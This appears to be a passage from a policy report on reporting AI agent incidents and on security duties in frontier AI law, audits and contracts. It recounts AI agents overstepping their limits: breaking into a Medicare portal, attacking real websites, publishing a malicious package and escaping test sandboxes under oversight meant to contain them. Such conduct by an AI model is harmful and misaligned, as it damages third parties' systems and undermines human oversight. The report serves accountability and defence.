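The released documents date the breach to a month before 18 July, the date given in some early coverage, including WBOI's *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke* (2026).

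Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* quotes Albanese's complaint that OpenAI had taken "way too long" to tell the government. OpenAI emailed Services Australia 83 days after the breach and at least 29 days after documenting the incident. A duty to notify immediately could have removed those 29 days, but Services Australia would still have heard almost eight weeks after the breach. OpenAI found the incident through a retrospective review of billions of agent runs, so only better monitoring at the time could have shortened the rest of the delay.

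OpenAI also sent the notice to an inbox meant for cybersecurity tips from the public, where it went unread for almost 36 hours. OpenAI's *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* may explain the choice, since under it staff should generally follow the recipient's own procedure for reporting weaknesses. That is sensible for a researcher reporting a software flaw, but a poor fit when the sender's own agent has already used the flaw, because the recipient then has an intrusion to investigate.

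OpenAI's email described the intrusion, explaining that its model had read parts of internal program files and settings and had created a small test file on the server. The company had found no evidence that the model reached patient records, and it offered a briefing and supporting evidence. But WBOI reported that Katy Gallagher, the minister responsible for the portal, said the government was not confident it knew what the agent had done until the briefing on 22 September.

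Andrew Charlton, an assistant minister, said that incident reports should be timely, complete and sent to the right place, and that OpenAI's had failed on these points. The Insider's *Австралия ужесточает контроль над ИИ* also reports, citing the Australian broadcaster ABC, that government sources thought it unlikely that OpenAI had broken Australian law. If they are right, a company can fail on all three points without breaking that law.

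If a duty had required private notice within 72 hours of 12 August, Services Australia would have heard by 15 August and could have taken the portal offline about a month earlier. The delay seems to have done little harm, since the data was aggregate and the government judged the impact low. The same delay could be dangerous if an agent entered a hospital's live systems.

### Incidents in cybersecurity tests

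On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that its models Opus 4.7 and Mythos 5, along with an internal model, had breached three real organisations during misconfigured tests dating back to April (Anadolu Agency, July 2026, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*). Mythos 5 placed a malicious package on PyPI, a public library of Python software, and the package ran on 15 systems.

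The disclosure came 91 to 120 days after the earliest tests, depending on when in April they took place. Judging whether Anthropic acted promptly also requires knowing when it first learned of the breaches. If it learned of them in late July, even a 24-hour deadline would have changed little, but a duty to review the logs after each test might have revealed the problem in spring.

The malicious package is a good reason to define broadly who must be notified. A developer may not know who has downloaded such a package, but PyPI's operators can remove it and warn users. A duty to notify only known victims would leave out PyPI's operators.

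ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* links to the outlet's report that misconfigurations at the evaluation firm Irregular led to incidents involving models from Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic. Google has also had an incident in tests run with Irregular.

OpenAI (2026) published its account of the Irregular incident on 4 August. The models were playing capture-the-flag, an exercise in which they break into a simulated system to find hidden information. Irregular had told them they had no internet access, but a configuration error left them connected. The fictional target happened to have the same name as a real domain, so a model attacked the real website. The model then found login details and used them to operate the site.

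Irregular told OpenAI on 29 July, and OpenAI published its account six days later. Irregular also paused the evaluations, and the affected third parties received notice. OpenAI does not give the date of the attack or its discovery, so readers cannot tell from the account how long the website's owner waited for notice.

The missing dates also matter for Meta and Google. A developer cannot warn anyone about a problem in an outside firm's test until the firm reports it or the developer's own monitoring detects it. The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents* describes Anthropic and Meta as reporting incidents months after they happened. A reporting duty on developers alone might not have helped much, because it would not have made Irregular report sooner. The evaluator needs its own deadline for telling its clients.

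If the fault is in an environment that several developers use, the evaluator should tell all of them at once. Otherwise one company may stop its tests while another's models continue to reach the internet. The access register would help by showing which models have used that environment and when.

The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government evaluator, had a similar delay in the same month. On 25 July, it began a test that allowed models to use the internet but not to attack anything outside a simulated network. It never told the models how they could and could not use the internet. On 28 July, after its monitoring picked up unusual data transfers, UK AISI identified unauthorised activity and contained it within about an hour. It told OpenAI on 3 August, six days after detection.

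UK AISI attributed two of the 19 events to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and the rest to another developer's models. In one of the two, GPT-5.6 Sol reused a GitHub access token that the other developer's agent had left public. To cancel the token, the other developer needed to hear about OpenAI's model as well as its own. A 72-hour rule would have brought OpenAI's notice forward to 31 July. The activity had already stopped by then, so rapid containment probably mattered more than earlier notice.

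### The legal clocks

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act are state laws on frontier AI. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but developers can use it to show they comply with the AI Act. The Next Web notes that OpenAI has signed the whole code. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* explains how the company meets its obligations in California and the EU.

The last column shows when each deadline would have expired if OpenAI had become aware of a qualifying incident on 12 August, and how late the 10 September email would have been.

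| Rule | Event | Deadline after discovery | Who receives the report | Medicare test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Critical safety incident | 15 days | California's Office of Emergency Services | 27 August, 14 days late |
| SB 53 | Critical safety incident with an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours | An appropriate public authority | 13 August, 28 days late |
| RAISE Act | Safety incident covered by the act | 72 hours | New York State | 15 August, 26 days late |
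| EU code | Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | 14 August, 27 days late |
| EU code | Serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days | Same | 17 August, 24 days late |
| EU code | Death of a person | 10 days | Same | 22 August, 19 days late |
| EU code | Serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment | 15 days | Same | 27 August, 14 days late |

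OpenAI would have missed every deadline in the table, but probably none of them applied. A critical safety incident under SB 53 involves death or bodily injury, harm from a catastrophic risk, or a model that deceives its developer in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. Unauthorised access to aggregate health statistics does not meet that definition. The RAISE Act does not take effect until 1 January 2027.

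The EU code's category for cybersecurity breaches comes closest because it includes cyberattacks, but the breach has to be serious, and Australian officials rated this one as low impact. The wiki incident would be even harder to classify, and The Next Web agrees with OpenAI that the European rules leave a gap there.

A more basic problem is that these reports go to public authorities in California, New York or Europe. None of the deadlines in the table would have required OpenAI to tell Services Australia. A legislature that wants to protect people whose systems an agent has entered needs to require developers to notify them separately, wherever they are.

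OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, published on 16 September, describes a voluntary process for disclosing incidents to the public, in which any employee can flag an incident for review. According to Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour*, OpenAI aims to publish straightforward cases within six business days and those needing a minor investigation within twelve. It has set no date for complex cases, including those that may require notice to a third party.

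This arrangement gives the most serious cases the loosest deadline. OpenAI says the Hugging Face incident would have gone on the reporting track that has no set date, according to The Korea Times' *OpenAI plans regular reports on unexpected AI behavior* (2026). A long investigation may be a good reason to delay a full public report, but the injured party shouldn't have to wait that long.

The framework is still an improvement on OpenAI's earlier practice of saving up several incidents for one report or adding them to the documents released with a new model. ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents* explains that the company can now publish a case before it has fully fixed the underlying behaviour. The reports cover what happened, how OpenAI discovered it and any harm it caused. Technical staff at OpenAI still decide which cases to publish.

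### What evaluators may see and publish

Evaluators are also partners, and what they can tell others depends on what the developer lets them see. An evaluator may need only the model and enough computing power to test the model's abilities, but it also needs monitoring records, internal messages and conversations with staff to find out whether the company detects and reports incidents. No test of the model would have revealed the warning signs that OpenAI's staff saw before the Hugging Face attack.

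Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance for audits. Auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them at the lower levels, but could rule out significant deception at the highest. The two highest levels are not yet feasible. METR argued in October 2026 that independent investigators should ideally have access to code and infrastructure comparable to an employee's.

OpenAI has given outsiders early versions of its models since GPT-4, according to its *Strengthening safety with external testing*. In September 2026 its chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to match Anthropic's plan for embedded evaluators with employee-level access. On 16 November the company signed agreements with four organisations. The table draws on ITPro and the terms thezvi quotes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

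| Evaluator | What it studies | Agreed access |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developer, and whether safeguards would detect it | Six people for four months; selected models, training data, monitoring systems and staff |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Versions of the model saved during that run, records of its attempts and monitoring records |
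| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests after training | Six weeks; selected models, test results, safety documents and staff |
| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | Its own researchers and analysis tools inside OpenAI |

Apollo has negotiated some useful protections. It will publish two reports, which will include the questions it could not assess. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence behind its conclusions, but may not ask it to remove a finding just because it is unfavourable. Apollo can then explain how the redactions affect its conclusions.

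A stricter rule applies to conversations with employees. Apollo can publish what it learns from them only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may report the refusal. Readers would then know that something is missing, but they could not judge its importance for themselves.

OpenAI also chooses which employees Apollo may speak to. Apollo has to send follow-up questions about confidential information through OpenAI, according to Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos* (2026). An employee who knows about an unreported incident may therefore never speak to Apollo, or may say less because OpenAI arranged the meeting.

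The other agreements have different limits. METR can set its own priorities, but only within the chosen training run, and a second assessment of OpenAI's monitoring still depends on agreement about its scope. Transluce cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. It hopes to do a broader eight-week study in early 2027 that would also examine how test results affect release decisions. Goodfire will publish some findings, but its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers, so its work seems closer to contract research than to an audit.

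Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) argues that an independent investigation would not let OpenAI decide so much of what the evaluators see. (The article discloses that the magazine's parent company is suing OpenAI.) thezvi welcomes the agreements but points out that they fall well short of Altman's promise. For instance, the evaluators cannot read the company's Slack messages, and none of them is tasked with checking whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments.

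The critics are right about the promise. The agreements can still produce good evidence on narrower questions, such as whether OpenAI's monitors missed bad behaviour in one training run, but they are much less useful for discovering incidents that OpenAI has failed to report.

More time, as well as more access, would help outside researchers. Those who investigated the Hugging Face incident had six days on site, and Mother Jones reports they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents. One of the researchers later said the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or missing important details.

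A legal duty could fix part of the problem by letting evaluators report a serious incident directly to a regulator, regardless of what their contract allows them to publish. The developer could still keep trade secrets out of the public report, but it could not use the contract to hide the incident from the regulator.

### The costs of early notice

Early notices will sometimes be wrong. When Albanese announced the Medicare breach, he mentioned three other Australian websites that OpenAI's agents might have interacted with. His deputy, Richard Marles, later said these interactions appeared entirely normal. Repeated corrections could lead recipients to take later warnings less seriously, and small agencies may not have the staff to investigate every warning.

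The best reply to this objection is to give notice in stages. The developer first sends the injured party a short private warning that separates what it knows from what it suspects, then adds details and corrections as the investigation continues. The EU code already provides for follow-up reports after the first one. In the Medicare case, a first notice could have identified the portal, the time and the weakness, and left the question of patient records open until OpenAI finished checking.

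Public notice can also expose a weakness before anyone has fixed it. After learning of the breach, the head of information security at Services Australia wanted OpenAI to publish nothing unless both sides agreed. His concern was reasonable while staff were still checking the logs. But a government agency may also want to avoid embarrassment, so a permanent veto would give it too much power.

A rule could instead delay public notice until the owner has fixed the weakness, but set a deadline for giving notice. Services Australia took its portal offline nine days before the public announcement, so even a short delay would have been enough. Where a weakness affects many organisations, the deadline might have to be later, and a regulator could approve an extension.

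The objection about discouraging tests deserves more weight. UK AISI gave its agents internet access and turned off some safeguards to find out what a real attacker could do. If every mishap in such a test brings bad publicity and a lawsuit, developers and evaluators may choose easier tests that reveal less. Hurel and colleagues warn against letting security concerns hinder safety-critical evaluation.

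California sued OpenAI on 16 November, alleging that it had misled the public about safety and created a public nuisance. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* reports that the complaint cites more than 80 losses of control that OpenAI itself had reported to the attorney general's office. The state is seeking penalties of $2,500 against each defendant for each proven violation. No court has ruled on the claims, but other developers' lawyers might conclude that volunteering information is risky.

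Staying silent is also risky. The complaint also alleges that nobody knows the full extent of OpenAI's violations because the company was not transparent, according to the Associated Press's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

A safe harbour protects people from certain legal consequences if they meet set conditions, which could reduce the incentive to stay silent. Brundage and colleagues recommend narrow ones for good-faith safety research and auditing. These safe harbours would protect only auditors who follow established good practice, and lawmakers would have to draft them so that injured people can still hold someone liable.

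For incident notices, a sensible version would stop regulators from penalizing a developer solely on the basis of a prompt and honest report. It would not excuse the intrusion or prevent the owner of a damaged system from claiming compensation. It should exclude developers that skipped basic precautions, such as checking that a supposedly offline test was offline. A developer that waited four weeks to tell a victim would lose the protection, so developers would have a reason to notify victims sooner.

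## Security duties in current law

The European Union's AI Act requires developers to keep their models secure. California, New York and Illinois instead require developers to publish a security plan and follow it, in statutes that share most of their wording.

The difference matters after a break-in. Suppose an intruder copies a model's weights using a contractor's stolen password. Under a direct duty, the regulator can argue that any careful developer would have required a hardware key, regardless of what this developer had promised. Under a publish-and-comply law, the regulator has to show that the developer violated its own published plan. That is easy if the plan required hardware keys for everyone who can reach the weights, but harder if it promised only access controls "appropriate to the risk", because the developer will say that it thought passwords were appropriate.

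A direct duty is harder on the developer, who may not learn what counts as adequate security until a regulator or court decides, long after the engineers chose the controls. With a published plan, the developer and the regulator both know the standard in advance, and the developer can revise the plan as attacks change.

Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) praised New York's RAISE Act, as the legislature first passed it, for requiring reasonable safety protocols, cybersecurity protections and safeguards. It argued that these requirements would give the public recourse against companies that failed to protect it. The governor then negotiated a replacement that repealed the earlier text and adopted California's approach. She signed it on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier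 AI Models* (2026).

### The EU AI Act and its code of practice

Article 55 of the AI Act requires the company behind a general-purpose model with "systemic risk" to ensure an adequate level of cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure. Models with systemic risk are roughly those capable enough to cause serious harm across the EU. The Act presumes a model is in this group if its training used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations.

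This rule requires an outcome but doesn't specify any controls or define "adequate". It covers the data centre as well as the model weights. The European Commission enforces it through its AI Office and can fine a company up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The rules took effect on 2 August 2025 for new models, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). The Commission's enforcement powers followed a year later, and companies have until 2 August 2027 to make older models comply. These duties apply to models that a company places on the EU market. It is less clear how they apply to a research model that the company never releases, such as the one that carried out most of the Hugging Face attack.

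The code of practice specifies some of what "adequate" requires. A developer that signs it commits to a Safety and Security Framework and must give the AI Office a complete, unredacted copy within five business days of finalising it. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's summary of the security part, the developer must keep strong digital and physical protections in place until it publicly releases the model or retires it.

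In the version published in July 2025, each signatory sets a security goal that states which attackers it intends to withstand. The goal has to cover outsiders who don't work for a state, insiders, and any other attackers the company expects, given what its models can do. That minimum is close to RAND's SL3. The goal has to cover foreign intelligence services only if the developer expects them to attack, though a company with one of the world's most capable models would struggle to justify not expecting this.

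The code also lists security measures in an appendix. Signatories are to use confidential computing where appropriate, protecting unreleased weights in use with attested trusted execution environments. They are also to put sandboxes, such as virtual machines, around models and to limit access to the weights to authorised people and software, with multifactor login. Signatories can use other measures if they achieve the same objective.

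The qualification "where appropriate" is sensible because the hardware is not yet ready for large training runs. It also lets a signatory comply without using the technology, if the signatory has a good explanation.

The code is voluntary. Following it is an accepted way for a company to show that it meets its legal duties. A company may take a different approach, but it then has to persuade the regulator that this approach also complies.

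### Three state laws built on one list

AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces the first of the state laws. SB 53 requires a large frontier developer to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a frontier AI framework explaining how it handles ten subjects. The seventh is cybersecurity to protect unreleased model weights from unauthorised modification or transfer by insiders or outsiders. The tenth is catastrophic risk from the developer's internal use of its models, including the risk that a model gets around oversight.

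The law does not define "unreleased". Read naturally, the term covers any weights the developer has not published, including those of a model that customers use over the internet. The law does not mention the know-how that RAND calls algorithmic insights, so a framework could omit protections for training methods and still cover all ten subjects.

SB 53 defines a frontier developer as one that has trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, counting later fine-tuning. A frontier developer is "large" if it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. The computing threshold is ten times the EU's, so a model trained with 5 × 10²⁵ operations would fall under the AI Act's presumption but not under SB 53.

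Under the revenue test, a start-up with billions from investors but few customers could train a model well above the compute threshold without having to publish a security plan. Its model would be as attractive to a thief as an equally capable one from a company with higher sales. The start-up would still have to report critical safety incidents and publish basic facts about each model it releases.

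The incident rule also has a gap, because theft of weights counts as a critical safety incident only if it results in death, bodily injury or a catastrophe. If an intelligence service copied a model and used it quietly, the developer would have no duty under this rule to tell California. The legislature chose this deliberately. An analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee lists, among the changes to the bill, narrowing some categories of incident to those that actually cause harm.

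The same changes cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* explains that the attorney general can seek up to that amount for each violation, depending on its severity. For a company that barely meets the revenue test, $1 million is 0.2% of a year's revenue. For a company with $20 billion in revenue, it is 0.005%. The EU's 3% ceiling for that larger company would be $600 million.

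The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* copies the ten subjects and both thresholds from California's law, but it requires a developer to describe "in detail" how it "handles" each subject. California's law requires a description of how the developer "approaches" each one. A New York court could therefore find a vague paragraph on weight security inadequate, even if the same paragraph satisfies California's law.

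New York also creates an office within its Department of Financial Services to administer the law and make rules. Developers pay for the office in proportional shares. Before a large developer develops, deploys or operates a frontier model in the state, it must file a disclosure statement naming its owners and three contacts. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one, including when a developer fails to follow its own framework.

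The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) again uses the ten subjects, the thresholds and New York's penalties. Its main addition is an annual independent audit.

According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), the Illinois Act's disclosure statements and whistleblower protections start on 1 January 2027, and its framework and audit duties start a year later. Nee's *Addressing emerging AI security requirements in new laws through AI model weights* says the weight-security duty also starts in 2027, but the Act puts that duty in the framework section, which applies from 2028.

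| Law | Who has the security duty | Who enforces it | Maximum penalty | When the duty applies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Companies with systemic-risk models, presumed above 10²⁵ operations | European Commission | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | August 2025, enforceable from August 2026 |
| California SB 53 | Developers above 10²⁶ operations and $500 million in revenue | State attorney general | $1 million per violation | January 2026 |
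| New York RAISE Act | Same thresholds | State attorney general | $1 million, then $3 million per violation | January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Same thresholds | State attorney general | $1 million, then $3 million per violation | January 2028 |

Developers that already have a framework for California will need few changes for the other two states. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine considers the three laws in effect a national standard, because developers of advanced models operate across the country.

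### Which controls the laws require

In the next table, "named" means the text mentions the control. "Implied" means a developer could hardly comply with the text without considering the control, but may choose a different one. The last column covers any duty to warn partners or the owners of affected systems, not the duty to report to public authorities.

| Law or code | Isolation | Identity-bound access | Trusted execution environments | Duty to warn partners and victims |
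|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Implied | Implied | Implied | Absent |
| EU code of practice (voluntary) | Named | Named | Named, where appropriate | Absent |
| California SB 53 | Implied | Implied | Implied | Absent |
| New York RAISE Act | Implied | Implied | Implied | Absent |
| Illinois SB 315 | Implied | Implied | Implied | Absent |

Some controls are more strongly implied than others. Under the state laws, developers are expected to protect against unauthorised transfer by insiders, which is hard to do without controlling who can open the weights. The case for isolation rests partly on the tenth subject, because a company worried about a model getting around oversight will want a boundary between the model and the internet. A trusted execution environment is one of several ways to protect weights, so a developer's framework could be complete without mentioning one.

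For the state laws, "implied" also means only that the plan should discuss the problem. The law then enforces whatever the plan says. Two companies could fully comply with the same statute even if one requires two people to approve every copy of the weights and the other requires only one.

This approach suits security less well than most subjects. A company can publish how it tests a model for dangerous biology knowledge without making the model more dangerous, but an exact account of its network defences would help attackers. All three states therefore let developers redact details that would endanger their cybersecurity. A developer must describe what it removed and why, as far as it safely can, and keep the full text for five years.

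As a result, the public version may be too vague to enforce because the enforceable details stay in the company's files. The EU avoids much of this problem for signatories because the AI Office gets the unredacted framework. The states could get closer to this by requesting the full text and reviewing it without publishing it.

The states can also act against false statements, because all three laws bar a large developer from making materially false or misleading statements about whether it follows its framework. If a company claims that only 20 people can reach the weights when 200 can, it could face enforcement even if its framework never set a limit. Statements made in good faith are exempt if they were reasonable in the circumstances, so a security team's honest miscount would probably be exempt.

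In *Trust but Verify*, a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) defend the general design of SB 53. They warn that regulating early may lock in bad policy, while waiting may leave the public exposed. SB 53 addresses this by letting companies design their own practices and requiring them to disclose evidence that can be used to write better rules later. The report identifies the level of detail required in companies' frameworks as one of the choices that will shape how California manages risk for years.

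They also accept that the law is a first step. They think California needs stronger outside evaluation and must ensure that the government gets enough information about serious incidents. Several contributors have since taken jobs with parties to the debate, including Anthropic, OpenAI and the California office that receives incident reports. These moves are a reason to look closely at the "verify" half of the argument, though they don't discredit it. For weight security, SB 53 mostly provides the state with documents, and it sets up no routine inspection to check that the controls described in them exist.

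### What an audit changes

Under California's SB 53, outsiders usually learn that a company has broken a security promise only after an incident or a tip from an employee. Illinois will require independent checks from 2028. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) calls this a move from disclosure to independent verification. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois joins growing state level effort to regulate frontier AI* (2026) found no equivalent duty in California or New York law in July. That comparison predates two California measures on AI auditors from September 2026, SB 813 and AB 1405.

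Each year, a large developer in Illinois must hire a third-party auditor with demonstrated competence and no financial interest in the company. The developer may not tie the auditor's fee to the result. The auditor gets all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of documents the developer has published. To protect its secrets, the developer can require the auditor to read documents on site and can restrict note-taking and copying.

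These rights go further than the voluntary agreements that OpenAI signed in November 2026. ITPro quotes the company as saying it gives assessors access "based on what each evaluation needs", so the two sides must negotiate what is needed. An Illinois auditor can instead cite the statute when requesting access. However, OpenAI's evaluators can investigate how models behave, while the Illinois auditor's task is to check compliance.

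The auditor must report whether the developer substantially complied, describe any material deviations, and assess the company's internal controls. The developer then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report, and to send that copy to the attorney general and the state's emergency management agency. Both can ask for access to the report, but the developer may still redact it, so the auditor may know more about the company's security than the officials who enforce the law.

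An audit works best when the framework contains promises the auditor can test. Suppose a developer promises that two people will approve every export of its weights, and the auditor checks 60 of the year's exports at random. If 5% of the year's exports lacked a second approval, the auditor has about a 95% chance of finding at least one of them (1 − 0.95⁶⁰). If only 1% lacked it, the chance falls to about 45%, and the auditor would need to check roughly 300 exports for a 95% chance.

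Audit sampling is more likely to catch repeated violations than isolated ones. This is a serious limit for weight security, because a thief needs only one improper export. If a developer promises that exporting model weights requires more than one approval, the auditor would do better to test whether the system refuses an export with only one, and then check who can switch the rule off.

If the framework commits the developer only to "appropriate approval procedures", neither method helps much. The auditor can confirm that a procedure exists and that somebody considered it appropriate. Illinois requires an audit of compliance but does not require the auditor to decide whether the plan would stop a capable attacker, so a developer with weak commitments and perfect records could pass.

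Audits might weaken or strengthen the commitments developers make in their frameworks. Lawyers may remove specific commitments because an auditor could find that the company broke them. But the framework must also explain how the company incorporates industry best practices, and an auditor who sees several developers will notice when one promises much less than the rest. Published reports would let customers and legislators make the same comparison, if the redactions leave enough detail.

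Auditors could also be lenient because they fear losing next year's contract, as sometimes happens in financial auditing. The ban on making an auditor's pay depend on its findings does not remove that incentive. A state could weaken it by choosing the auditor itself or by requiring developers to change auditors every few years, but Illinois does neither.

The Illinois Act lets a developer comply by following an equivalent federal law, but only if that law also requires independent audits. California's similar provision covers only incident reporting.

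### Enforcement so far

Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to request information from developers, obtain access to their models and order recalls. A request for information is the mildest of these powers, but it suits security well because the Commission can ask how a company set its security goal or who can copy the weights before any theft occurs.

The largest American case, California's November 2026 suit against OpenAI, relies on older law rather than SB 53. Attorney General Rob Bonta filed it in San Francisco Superior Court against the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group. The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026) reports that the complaint alleges a public nuisance and violations of the state's Unfair Competition Law.

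The nuisance claim is that OpenAI put the public at risk by testing dangerous models without adequate safeguards. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports that Bonta's office called the Hugging Face attack "entirely foreseeable" because the company chose to test such models in a flawed environment without proper oversight. The competition claim covers unfair practices and misleading statements. The state says OpenAI assured the public that its tests ran under strict controls while it ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped.

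Accounts of the suit do not explain why the state relied on these laws, but SB 53 would have been hard to apply. Most of its security provisions concern unreleased weights, and nobody has reported that any weights left OpenAI. Its provisions on agents that escape control concern catastrophic risk, meaning a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The state would have had to connect the attack to harm on that scale or find a specific promise in OpenAI's framework that the company broke.

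General law avoids both problems and works much like a direct security duty, since the question is whether OpenAI behaved acceptably. Its usual drawback still applies, because no statute specified in advance how strong OpenAI's sandbox had to be, and the court may have to decide that in hindsight.

The fines may be the least important part of the case. At $2,500 per violation, they would total $400,000 if the court counted each of the 80 known incidents once against each of the two defendants. The total could be far higher if the court counted every misled customer.

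The Associated Press reports that the state also wants OpenAI to change how it operates and give up profits from practices the state calls risky. According to Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026), the suit would force the company to set up monitoring systems and secure testing environments. If Bonta wins such an order, isolation would become compulsory for OpenAI, although no American frontier AI statute mentions it. The order would probably have to be more precise than any of those statutes so that a judge could tell whether OpenAI had obeyed it.

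Bonta opened his investigation in September and served a subpoena later that month. According to The Vanguard USA, the complaint accuses OpenAI of responding with public information, "self-serving blog posts" and redacted messages. If that is accurate, it shows that a state can verify little without a right to inspect, even after the company has admitted to the incidents. Other states are also seeking information from OpenAI. The Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* (2026) describes a coalition that contends the company failed to test and deploy its technology responsibly.

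OpenAI replies that it has investigated openly, published technical and independent reports, notified affected organisations and strengthened its safeguards. According to AFP's *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack, says it endangered the public* (2026), OpenAI spokesman Drew Pusateri said that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI lab has identified.

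He has a point about the other developers, since Anthropic, Meta and Google have had incidents too. That could help OpenAI argue that its precautions were normal for the industry at the time. It would help less against the claim about misleading statements, which depends on what OpenAI told the public about its own tests and what it knew then.

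## Security terms in contracts, procurement and government agreements

If California wins its case, a judge could order OpenAI to secure its tests in specific ways. Two companies can create equally specific duties by contract. For example, a developer that rents servers to run its model can refuse to send the weights until the cloud host promises to protect them. The host can decline, but once it signs, a court can enforce the promise.

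### How a contract makes a control compulsory

The contract first has to specify the control. A term such as "Nobody may copy the weights without approval from two people on the attached list" leaves the parties much less to argue about than a promise of "industry-standard security", whose meaning depends on what the industry does.

The host then has to provide evidence that it complies, such as a monthly copy of its approval log. Because the host prepares that log itself, the developer also needs a right to audit the host's systems, either directly or through an outside firm. Large hosts tend to resist this because an inspector might see other customers' data. They may instead offer a report from their own independent auditor, such as a SOC 2 report. The Frontier Model Forum mentions SOC 2 as a standard that contracts sometimes require. One report costs less than a separate inspection for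 every customer, but the auditor may not have tested the particular rule the developer negotiated.

The contract should also require notice when a security control is breached, even if nothing was stolen. If one employee exported the weights alone for a legitimate reason, the two-person rule still failed, and someone could steal the weights the same way.

The usual remedy for a broken contract is money, which works poorly when model weights are stolen. If the weights cost $200 million to train and the contract caps the host's liability at one year's fees, $20 million, the developer could recover at most a tenth of the training cost. It might struggle to prove even that loss, because it still has its own copy. People the thief later harms generally can't sue under a contract they never signed. A right to suspend the service and withdraw the weights is more useful, since the developer can exercise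 it before there is any loss to prove.

Finally, the host may hire a maintenance firm that has no contract with the developer. A flow-down term requires the host to put the same conditions in its contracts with subcontractors. Notification deadlines can still add up. If the maintenance firm, the host and the developer each have 72 hours to notify the next party, the customer may hear of an incident nine days after it was discovered. The contracts can avoid this by counting every deadline from the first discovery.

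### Four invented clauses

The four clauses below and the numbers in them are invented. A real contract would also need definitions and remedies. The first clause is for an evaluator that tests a developer's model.

An invented clause on isolation might read, "The Evaluator shall run the Model only in virtual machines that cannot connect to the public internet. Before each test, and after every change to the network settings, the Evaluator shall try to reach ten outside addresses that the Developer picks that day and send the Developer the results. If any attempt succeeds, the Evaluator shall not start the test."

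Each attempt either succeeds or fails, so the two sides have little to dispute. Choosing the ten addresses on the day of the check makes it harder for the evaluator to block only those. A check like this might have caught the configuration error at Irregular, where a supposedly offline test was online. It could still miss an unusual route to the internet, so the developer should vary the type of connection as well as the address.

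> This is an invented clause on identity-bound access. The Host shall let only people on the Access List copy the Weights. The list shall never exceed ten names, including everyone who can change it. Two people on the list shall approve each copy, using separate hardware keys. When someone leaves the project, the Host shall remove them from the list within one hour.

An auditor can count the names, ask one listed person to attempt a copy alone, and confirm that the system blocks it. The auditor can also compare staff departure dates with the access log to check whether the host met the one-hour limit. The count includes administrators because the earlier calculation showed that a few of them can undo most of the benefit of a two-person rule.

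An invented clause on trusted execution environments might read: "The Developer shall release the key to the Weights only to a machine that has produced, in the past five minutes, a valid attestation for software on the Approved List. The Developer shall remove a program from the Approved List within 24 hours of learning of a serious flaw in it, and shall log every release of the key."

A customer's auditor could start a machine with one altered file and request the key, then request it again with an hour-old attestation. Both requests should fail. The word "serious" is the hardest part to test, so the parties could replace it with a minimum score on a published severity scale. This control also gives the developer an unusually quick remedy against a host that breaks its promises, which is to stop releasing the key to new machines.

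An invented clause on partner disclosure reads, "A party that finds evidence that the Model, or anyone using access under this contract, has entered a system without permission shall notify the other party and the system's owner within 72 hours of when any employee or subcontractor first records the evidence. The notifying party shall telephone the recipient's emergency contact and state the times, the network addresses and what it does not yet know."

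Timestamps show whether notice was given on time, and the parties can test the emergency number with a practice call twice a year. In the Medicare case, a phone call would have avoided relying on an inbox that went unread. However, Services Australia was not a party to the contract, so it could have enforced the clause only if the contract expressly gave system owners that right.

### Defence procurement

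Congress has ordered the US Department of Defense to write security terms for AI contractors. The order became law on 18 December 2025 as part of the annual defence policy law, the National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal 2026. AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025) reproduces the text.

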